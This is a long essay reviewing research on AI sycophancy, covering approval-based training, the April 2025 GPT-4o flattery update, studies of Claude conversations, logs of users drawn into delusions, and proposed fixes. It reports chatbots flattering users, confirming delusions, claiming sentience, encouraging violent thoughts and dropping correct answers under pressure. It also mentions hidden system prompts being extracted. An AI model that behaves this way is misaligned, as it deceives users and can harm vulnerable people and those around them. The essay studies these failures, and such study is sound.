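The case against training assistants on approval is that users usually rate a reply before they can find out whether it was right. Suppose 100 users each tell an assistant something they believe, and 30 of them are wrong. Suppose they rate the conversation 4.4 out of 5 when the assistant agrees with them and 3.8 when it corrects them, close to the satisfaction scores for Naveed and Fain's default and accuracy-first versions. An assistant that agrees with everyone averages 4.4, while one that corrects the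 30 averages 4.22. A company that goes by the ratings will therefore pick the assistant that agreed with the 30 users who were wrong.

Later ratings could reverse this. If users who discovered the mistake changed their rating to 2, the honest assistant would score higher only if at least eight of the 30 discovered it. People may well notice a wrong train time quickly, but they may never find out whether they were unfair to a colleague, and models readily flatter users on that kind of question.

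A company could ignore ratings and count how often people return, but this would probably favour the same assistant. In Hall and Hart's experiment, people were keener to return to the validating chatbot, and Cheng and colleagues found the same with models that endorsed users' behaviour. Systems designed for a goal other than pleasing people can also return users' own views to them. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, argue that search tools designed to give the most relevant results can keep people's differing beliefs from converging. For example, a search for "signs a coworker hates you" will return results that support that suspicion.

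The data don't suggest that seeking users' approval leads to ever more flattery. Naveed and Fain's flattering versions earned no more approval than the default, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's thirty-decision experiment, people were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose the flattering chatbot again. The default may already be about as agreeable as most users want. But it is not harmless, since in Naveed and Fain's tests it lost far more correct answers under pressure than the accuracy-first version did.

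Some assistants that give other points of view keep users' approval. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, studied people with varying levels of belief in conspiracies. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints* reports that such chatbots tended to earn the trust of conspiracy believers, who might seem least likely to accept them. These chatbots don't have to tell anyone they are wrong, which may be why people accept them more easily than the accuracy-first version.

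### Choosing a like-minded assistant

Some people would reply that adults can decide for themselves. They already choose newspapers and friends who share their values, and nobody thinks a company should stop them. A few PRISM participants clearly wanted an assistant that mirrored their views. There may be no neutral assistant to offer them instead, since participants who complained of bias named slants in opposite directions, from Western and "white male" to "woke". Participants also differed more over how important it was for an AI to reflect their values than over any of the other six qualities, which is a reason to let people choose.

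This is a good argument for letting a religious user have an assistant that answers from within their religion, but a weaker defence of the agreement that researchers have mostly measured. A user who wants replies in line with their faith hasn't asked the assistant to abandon a correct answer when they push back. Nor have they asked it to tell them they were fair to Maya when they weren't, and their religion may teach that they should apologise to her.

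People also have to know what they are choosing. A reader who buys a conservative newspaper knows it is conservative and can allow for its slant. Users who think an agreeable assistant is impartial can't do the same, and they may not think they have chosen anything. Some people who told the PRISM researchers that AI shouldn't influence its users might be happy with an assistant that reinforced their views, because it wouldn't feel like influence.

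Some commentators hold users partly responsible for how assistants behave. Heterodox Academy's *Could Artificial Intelligence undermine constructive disagreement?* attributes assistants' habit of affirming users mostly to commercial competition and users' choices. Lee assigns half the responsibility to users, because their ratings and return visits trained the models to agree. But clicking "like" on a pleasant reply doesn't mean a person wants an assistant that agrees by default. The PRISM survey came closer to asking people how they wanted assistants to behave in general, and the most common request was for the truth.

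A user's choice of assistant also doesn't account for its effects on other people. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI. Of the 449 who had used it for counselling or mental health, 17.8% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey didn't record whether the AI had simply agreed with them. If it had, some of the harm would have fallen on partners who hadn't chosen the assistant.

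Companies that want to give people a like-minded assistant would also struggle to infer from ratings what each person wants. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict which replies people would prefer, information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of what everyone likes. *PRISM-X* (2026), which followed up with 530 of the original participants two years later, found that training a model on one person's ratings was only marginally better than using everyone's. Direct requests were more informative. Participants who had asked in writing for shorter answers later gave less weight to length, whereas their general priorities did not predict how much they rewarded it.

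## Evidence from deployed assistants and individual cases

In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval more weight in training ChatGPT, then withdrew the resulting update within days. That episode, the studies of real conversations and the reports of people who became deluded all cover things that a short experiment could miss. But in most of this evidence, nobody assigned people to different assistants, so it is hard to establish cause and effect.

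### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

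Users had complained loudly about GPT-4o's sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a reply in which the model called a plan to sell excrement as a gag gift "genius". A post in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* quotes a reply that includes the words "You are divine and chosen".

Willison also published the system prompts from before and after Sunday's change, obtained by someone known for extracting hidden prompts. The old prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new one read, "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

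OpenAI said that the "vibe" phrase in GPT-4o's system message, which told the model to mirror its users, didn't cause the flattery that followed an update, although Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, had earlier said that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*). Observers told Willison that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. If earlier versions of GPT-4o had the same instruction and flattered people less, the instruction can't have been enough to cause flattery on this scale. The update also changed the model itself, as the newsletter Interconnects points out.

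The tone-matching instruction may still have contributed. OpenAI says it changed the prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, but the new wording both dropped that instruction and banned flattery. Even if the new prompt worked, we couldn't tell which change helped.

OpenAI mostly blames the training, which uses several reward signals to score the model's replies. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and so produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

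The standard tests before launch generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although their concerns were more about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. It launched the new version because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and has since called this "the wrong call".

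The episode is the best real example of how user approval can mislead a developer. OpenAI's test users apparently liked the more flattering model, which complicates Naveed and Fain's finding that more flattery did not increase approval. But OpenAI published no figures, so the difference could have been tiny.

The A/B test had a comparison group, so it could also have shown whether the new version affected users' reasoning if it had included a few questions with known answers and asked people how sure they were. OpenAI instead recorded ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. The episode is therefore good evidence about how an assistant becomes sycophantic, but almost no evidence about how several days of flattery affected people's beliefs.

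Willison had suspected that ChatGPT's memory feature made the flattery worse. OpenAI said that memory had done so in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. That uncertainty is reasonable, because Jain and colleagues later found that a memory profile made some models much more agreeable but had no significant effect on another.

### A week of conversations with Claude

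*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers were from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They call a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone values or what they did afterwards, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment.

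Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three kinds of potential. For beliefs, letting a mistaken statistic pass counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. For value judgments, a user asking to be told whether they are a good person would count as moderate. For actions, a user handing over many decisions in different parts of their life counts as severe.

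| What the conversations contained | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
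| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

Low rates can still affect many people. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, if its rate were the same as Claude's.

But these rates are so low that a few mistakes by the classifier could change them substantially. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to one in 2,000 harmless conversations, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Opus came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this is a weak test. On a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Other errors lower the rates. The screening step lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who act on bad advice seldom come back to tell the assistant. Sharma and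 colleagues think the rates of actual harm are probably underestimates, and they warn against treating any of the figures as precise.

When an assistant might have distorted a user's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with the user and rarely by making things up. These cases were most often about what another person thought or felt, which is also what the user wants to know about Maya. In some of the severe cases, users read conspiracies into technical glitches or conversations at work, and the assistant answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, and in most of these conversations the distortion grew over time.

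This resembles the feedback loop in the formal models, but the transcripts can't show that the agreement made the beliefs grow, because nobody knows what the same users would have come to believe with a more sceptical assistant, or with none. Opus also had only the conversation, so it couldn't check whether a user's claims were true. An assistant that agreed that a user's former partner was stalking them, for example, may have been right.

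In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users gave much worse ratings when they had acted against their values, but Opus often identified those cases because users expressed regret, so low ratings were to be expected. The pattern fits the earlier argument that people rate agreement before they can know whether it was warranted, but it doesn't show how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them.

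Anthropic trains Claude using preference models, not just users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These models learn to predict which reply people would prefer, then score replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not reduce the share of disempowering replies or raise it much. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but this part of training still did little to discourage such replies.

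### Chat logs from people who became deluded

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studies people who had already come to harm. The researchers collected the logs of 19 users through a survey and the Human Line Project, an organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

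The researchers drew up a list of 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 for each behaviour, using the three preceding messages as context. For most behaviours, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. On a sample of 560 messages, these labels agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, though agreement was much lower for some behaviours than others.

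Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots said or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One chatbot told a user that their insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with some form of sycophancy as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures exaggerate the problem because they include messages that summarise what the user has just said. These summaries made up 36.3% of chatbot messages, and good listeners use them too. Messages that claim grand significance are stronger evidence of flattery.

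Some of the agreement was dangerous. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and chart. One passage gives 17% instead, probably by mistake, because 16.7% is the chart's figure for how often the chatbot discouraged violence.

Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots heavily without becoming deluded. GPT-4o may have attributed grand significance to other users' ideas about as often. If so, its flattery might still have harmed these 19 people, but some other factor would have to explain why it harmed them and not others. The same problem affects the finding that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Affectionate messages from a chatbot may keep people talking, or people who are already attached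 may talk for longer.

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, the study that found signs of influence in both directions, also estimated how long each kind of influence lasts, using the same people's logs. When a user endorsed a delusion, the chatbot immediately became much more likely to endorse one too, but this effect faded quickly. The chatbot's influence on the user started less than a quarter as strong but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the stronger of the two. The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

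One reading is that the chatbot picks up a delusion from the user and then sustains it by staying consistent with its own earlier replies. If so, starting a new conversation should help, as long as the chatbot doesn't remember the old one. But a worsening illness could still explain the delusion in both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies.

### Torres, Brooks and the cases that reach the public

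Two cases reported by *The New York Times* partly prompted Chandra and colleagues to simulate a user misled by a flattering chatbot. In one, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. In the other case, Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

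Transcripts show that Torres and Brooks both eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering them and carried on anyway. In the simulation, warning users about flattery removed nearly all of the effect, but those users had the warning from the start. Torres and Brooks became suspicious only after the chatbot had influenced them. A person in that position has to give up an existing belief as well as distrust the next reply.

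Brooks helped found a support group called the Human Line Project, which had around 200 members when Michigan Public (2026) reported on it in January. The group had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote about it in February 2026. By May it had collected 414 from 31 countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*, which draws on a BBC investigation. The increase doesn't show that the problem was getting worse, because a running total can only go up and more people learn about the group with each news story.

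*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes the clinical case of a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then turned to it for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he became manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He entered a psychiatric ward and recovered after his discharge. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

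Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It does, since the man had no known history that would explain them. But people often have their first manic episode in their twenties, and someone who is becoming manic tends to sleep less and talk more. Heavy chatbot use could therefore be an early symptom of mania as well as a cause, and each could make the other worse.

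Cases like these show what can happen, but not how often. OpenAI said in April 2025 that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in 10,000 of them had a first episode of psychosis or mania in a given year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 50,000 people, many of whom would probably tell ChatGPT about their delusions. A few hundred reports could come from this group even if chatbots never made anyone worse. But the number of people harmed could also be far higher than 414, because someone who still believes the delusion has no reason to contact a support group.

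In the conversations with Claude, the potential for disempowerment tended to be greater the more vulnerable a user seemed. The assistant may agree more readily with people in distress, or people in distress may ask more often to be told that they are right. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, says that troubling cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems, though they also occur in people without any. Typically the person has been using a chatbot for hours on end, often instead of seeing people, sleeping or eating.

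None of this conflicts with the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which an agreeable assistant left users no more certain than a neutral one. If a flattering assistant sent one user in 10,000 into a spiral, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of including no such user. Trials of that size can measure small changes in many people but will usually miss rare, severe harm.

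### Whether newer models behave differently

Most of the known cases involve GPT-4o, now an old model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by replaying real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions. It used 589 stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. After each user message, a new model read the conversation so far and wrote its own reply. The original conversation then continued unchanged, so the new model's replies never affected what the user wrote next. GPT-5.1 judged each reply for 16 behaviours.

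| Model | Replies with delusional content | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | About 21% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | About 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |

The original chatbots are a poor baseline because the researchers picked conversations in which the chatbot had gone wrong, and even the same model would do better on a second try by chance. GPT-4o did do better, although the absence of features such as memory and the original system prompt may also have helped. It is fairer to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 on the same test, where delusional content fell from 50.3% to 15.6%. GPT-5.4 also discouraged violence or self-harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots.

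A newer or larger model isn't necessarily safer on every measure. GPT-4o was more sycophantic than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-5.4 was no less sycophantic than GPT-4 Turbo. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or claimed a bond with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% of replies versus 13.6%).

Longer conversations made several of these behaviours more common. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before a conversation in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for delusional content in the earlier messages. They found no clear effect on sycophancy. Safety tests that use only short conversations will therefore miss some of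 what happens in long ones.

The replay method could make new models look worse or better than they are. In the test, a model has to continue a conversation that another chatbot has already taken in a bad direction, when it might have prevented the next seventeen messages by objecting at the third. The test includes no memory from earlier conversations, which real products often have, and this could make models look better. Moore and colleagues also suspect that odd names left by the anonymisation could have allowed models to detect that they were being tested.

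In Claude's rated conversations, by contrast, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. The share of conversations on risky subjects also grew, but the rates rose within those subjects too.

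Sharma and colleagues suggest another explanation: as models make fewer plain mistakes, people have less reason to leave feedback about mistakes, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback that remains. This could happen without the model getting worse. The replays are better evidence of how models have changed because every model answers the same messages. But they measure replies, and nobody has published figures on whether fewer users now develop delusions. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

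## Designs that keep rapport without automatic agreement

GPT-5.4 produced far less delusional content than GPT-4o in the replayed conversations, so later models can evidently behave better. Developers also want people to enjoy using an assistant. Much of what makes an assistant pleasant to talk to, such as plain words and a little sympathy, doesn't require it to agree with the user, so the two aims conflict less than they seem to. A designer has to decide what may vary between users, what the assistant should remember, and when it should object. Researchers have tested several fixes, but mostly by scoring the models' replies rather than measuring their effects on users.

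### What may vary from user to user

An assistant can probably match a user's language, formality and preferred length with little risk, since experiments have found few signs that style alone changes what people believe. But it shouldn't copy poor organisation. Zhou and colleagues found that models answer badly organised requests with badly organised text, which doesn't help someone who wants a better email. Slang can also express confidence, so an assistant can answer "lol" with "lol" but should write "def" only when the evidence is strong.

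Users could also choose the style themselves. Brandt and Wang, whose adaptive chatbot pleased people less than a fixed one, favour adaptation that users can see and control. ChatGPT users can pick a base style and adjust warmth and emoji use in a settings menu, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). But in January 2026 OpenAI also changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant so that it would better adapt its tone to the context. Users don't control that adaptation in the same way.

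Companies should test whether an assistant's warmth setting affects its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that merely instructing some models to be warm made them less accurate when users stated false beliefs. A company could ask the same factual questions at every setting, with and without a false belief included, and compare the number of correct answers.

An assistant should give everyone the same facts, but good advice often depends on the person. Someone who is about to leave a company has less reason to sort things out with a colleague than someone who will share an office with her for years. New evidence or a different goal is a reason to change the answer, but the user's opinion alone usually isn't a good reason. If two people describe the same four days of silence from a colleague, they should get the same estimate of whether she dislikes them, even if one begins "she can't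 stand me" and the other "I'm sure it's nothing".

The assistant also has to check the evidence users offer. SycEval is the study behind the sycophancy rates used in the formal models. Iyer reports that the models it tested were most likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when an objection came with a citation that looked legitimate, even if it wasn't.

### The published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) requires that the facts in a reply stay the same however the user phrases the question. The assistant may sympathise with the user's reasons for holding an opinion, but it may not change its position just to agree. When people ask for criticism, it should be a "firm sounding board" rather than a "sponge that doles out praise". It may not tell white lies either.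 For example, if a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, the assistant may not say it's sure she will.

In one of the document's examples of good and bad replies, a user wants an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. The good reply praises the odd details, suggests adding a sensory one, and mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The bad reply is just as friendly and contains nothing false, but it doesn't mention the syllable pattern. So OpenAI counts telling only selected truths as a failure. Chandra and colleagues found this behaviour the hardest for an informed user to guard against.

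In another example, a user quotes a definition of the US electoral college and calls it "kind of bad". OpenAI labels one reply sycophantic because it calls the definition great, even though this contradicts the user. A second reply ends up agreeing with the user, but OpenAI labels it only "not constructive". These labels are puzzling. Perhaps OpenAI assumes that the user wrote the definition and wants reassurance. If so, the assistant has to guess what a user wants to hear before it can avoid saying it for that reason alone.

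*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says Claude should be exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring. Claude may adapt its tone and style to the setting, but its underlying values should stay the same. The constitution also rules out white lies and false impressions created by selective framing. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, says it is fine for Claude to tell people things that are hard to hear, provided it isn't harsh, because doing so is a way of caring about them.

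The companies differ more in method than in goals. Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgment in the situation than its predecessor did, while OpenAI's document has many specific examples and ranks whose instructions prevail. Users and developers can override OpenAI's rule against sycophancy. In one example, a frustrated user says they don't want to hear both sides, and in the approved reply the assistant promises to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. Mirroring a user's perspective on request is less dangerous than doing so covertly because the user knows the replies are one-sided and can discount them, as the informed user in the formal models does. But a user who asks for this in the middle of an argument may have forgotten the request an hour later.

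Models don't always follow written rules. When OpenAI tested its models against its Model Spec, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures cover everything in the document, so a model could score 87% and still flatter people often. OpenAI has also revised the text. In October 2025 it extended its guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania, where the assistant should acknowledge feelings without reinforcing false ideas. In August 2026 it clarified what the assistant should do when a user's question rests on a false or unsupported premise.

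### What memory should store

In tests by Jain and colleagues, a memory profile made some models much more agreeable, so designers have good reason to limit what a profile stores. Style preferences, such as short answers or no emoji, seem fairly safe, as do facts the assistant will need again, such as a nut allergy. Praise for the user is harder to justify, because a line such as "user is very perceptive about people" would do little except help the assistant flatter the user.

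Stored notes are most awkward when they concern other people's feelings. Suppose the user guesses on Friday that Maya dislikes them, and the assistant stores "Maya dislikes the user". When the user complains about Maya again two weeks later, the assistant treats the dislike as established. It repeats the user's guess to them as fact, though neither has learned anything new. A note that reads "On Friday the user said Maya hadn't replied since Monday" records the evidence without the conclusion, and shows where the claim came from and how old it is.

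This design follows from how double counting works, but it is untested because Jain and colleagues didn't vary what the profiles contained. They suspect that the instruction to personalise replies matters more than the stored information. If so, rewriting that instruction would help more than rewriting the notes. The new instruction could tell the model to use the profile only for manner and relevant facts.

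In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that people need to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. OpenAI was writing about its rules, not about memory, but the argument is also a reason to let users read such notes. A user who saw "Maya dislikes the user" in the assistant's memory might at least notice that the only source was their own complaint.

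### Instructions, blinding and questions

Telling a model to stop flattering people may not make it impartial. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such instructions on cases in which the user was one of the parties. A small Qwen model heavily favoured the user whatever the instruction. When told "don't be sycophantic", GPT-4.1 favoured the other side by an average of 5.9 logits (units on a logarithmic scale of odds), whereas under the other instructions it favoured the user by 2.5 to 6.6 logits. With that instruction, someone who asked GPT-4.1 about a quarrel would be at a disadvantage merely because they were the one asking.

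Blinding, the approach named in the title, avoids this problem because a model can't favor or disfavor the user if its input doesn't reveal which party that is.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested a related idea, removing the user's opinion before the model answers. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each into ten other versions, including plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that…") and convictions ("I am convinced that…"), for and against. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times each. Two models then scored every reply from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

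Replies to the questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues estimate that the odds of a more sycophantic reply were about 16 times higher when the user made the same claim as a plain statement. The odds more than doubled again when the user presented it as a belief, but rose only about 10% more when the belief became a conviction. Making a claim at all mattered far more than how firmly the user held it, although sycophancy did rise steadily with the user's certainty, as the paper describes.

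They then had models turn statements into questions before answering. The percentages below are calculated from their estimates and compare each method with a similar prompt without a fix.

| What the model did with the user's statement | Odds of a more sycophantic reply |
|---|---|
| Answered it "without being sycophantic" | Down 46% |
| Restated it as a question, then answered the question | Down 62% |
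| Answered a question that another model had written from it | Down 81% |

The last method may work best because the answering model receives only the question, not the user's position on it. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less, lowering the odds by about 21%.

The absolute differences are harder to interpret. Dubois and colleagues report a gap of 24 percentage points between questions and other messages. That would be 3.6 points on their 15-point scale, which seems large when the median reply scored only 1. The two scoring models also differed a good deal in how sycophantic they rated replies overall, but both scored every reply, so this shouldn't favour one method over another.

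A more serious limit is that none of the 40 questions had a correct answer, so a model could score well by answering "it depends" to everything. The tests also used single, model-written messages, and no users read the replies. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting might change what a person meant, and suggest exceptions for people who want reassurance. Someone who writes "my father died and I believe I let him down" should not get a balanced discussion of whether they did.

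A faithful rewrite of a user's opinion as a question can still keep the user's narrow focus. "Does Maya's silence since Monday mean she dislikes the user?" no longer contains an opinion, but dislike is still the only explanation it mentions. "Why might a colleague not reply for four days?" would be a better question, but an automatic rewriter that preserves the user's meaning wouldn't produce it.

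Users can rephrase their beliefs as questions themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary advises people to ask "Is X true?" instead of saying they believe X. The same habit would have helped the students repairing code.

Cheng and colleagues found that an even simpler change, having the model begin its reply with "wait a minute", makes it more critical. This is presumably because a model continues the text so far, and doubt naturally follows those words. The same opening could also make it doubt a user who is right. In October 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech reported that a single instruction cut replies affirming delusions by 73.8% in a simulation. A cut of that size would lower a rate of 40% to about 10%, but a deluded user would still get many such replies over a long conversation. Both results are about the models' replies and don't show what users go on to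 believe.

### Training a model to agree less

Training can change a model's habits without an instruction in every conversation. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) is an early example, using Google's PaLM models. Those models would endorse an obviously wrong sum if the user did, even though they rejected it when the user gave no opinion. After further training on artificial examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the right answer, the models followed users' mistakes less and repeated users' opinions less on questions without a correct answer.

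The method worked best when the researchers first removed examples about claims the model couldn't judge. If a model doesn't know whether a claim is true, an example that rewards ignoring the user doesn't teach it when to do so, and the user may well know better.

Three years later, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested models with prompts in which a reliable-looking source contradicted the user. The models agreed with the source more often, which is encouraging because it means they don't agree only with users. The researchers then located and deleted a tiny set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that supported sycophancy in open models. This reduced sycophancy and preserved most other abilities, but it also made the models worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

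A model altered in this way might disagree when a user insists that the capital of France is London, but it might also ignore a user who writes "actually, Maya replied this morning". Developers therefore need to measure both how often a model gives in to bad corrections and whether it still accepts good ones. These studies, too, tested only models.

### Friendly disagreement with real users

The vignette experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes closest to a trial of warm disagreement. Some participants read a friendly reply that told them they were in the wrong. Tone made no significant difference, so friendliness doesn't seem to have weakened the criticism, at least when the offence was only imagined.

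In Sun and Wang's self-driving car experiment, compliments made a chatbot seem less authentic only when it also took the user's side. This suggests that a chatbot can be pleasant and keep its position without seeming false, but the evidence is weak because participants barely noticed the difference in warmth.

Neither experiment tested whether sympathy should come before a correction, as it often does in OpenAI's examples. A trial could keep the correction the same and vary only whether sympathy comes before it, after it or not at all. It would need to measure whether people absorbed the correction, because a comforting first sentence could make them more willing to read on, or it could persuade them that the assistant agrees, especially since Cheng and colleagues found that people often take even neutral replies as support.

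One design is to present balanced evidence. The news chatbots that gave several viewpoints kept the trust of people who believed in conspiracies. The thirty-decision experiment also suggests this design can help, since its default chatbot raised some considerations against people's leanings and made their decisions slightly more accurate.

### Judging influence by comparison with deliberation

Those gains in accuracy came from problems with known answers. A question such as how to reform taxes has no known answer, so we can't use accuracy to tell whether an assistant that changed someone's mind informed or manipulated them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing the assistant's influence with that of a deliberative poll.

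The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they survey the same people again. If conversations with an assistant move opinion in the same directions as this deliberation does, that counts in the assistant's favour. People can accept this test without agreeing on which opinions are right, as long as they think deliberation is a fair way to change someone's mind.

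Hewitt and colleagues used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including voting, energy, taxes and chatbots. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals for about ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted about travel.

People's answers to the political questions moved by an average of 0.94 points, up or down, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that will be ordinary variation in how people answer the same question twice. But the average shift on each proposal also tended to go in the same direction as in the original poll, and the group that talked about travel showed no such pattern. The similarity to the poll therefore seems to come from discussing the political questions.

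The chatbots did worse than the polls in one respect, because they didn't bring people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but not with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation, since a chatbot flatters its user more than a stranger from the other party would. They didn't test this, and the increase in spread wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group (p = .07).

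The spread matters because the benchmark's main measure can miss flattery. Suppose half the participants start at 7 on a proposal and half at 3, so the average is 5.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| After a deliberative poll | 6.5 | 4 | 5.25 |
| After a flattering assistant | 7.75 | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The average rises by a quarter of a point in both cases, although the poll moved people's opinions closer together and the assistant moved them further apart. In the actual data, the match with the polls held up among people who started with similar opinions, so flattery alone is less likely to explain it. A developer using the benchmark would still want to report the spread alongside the average.

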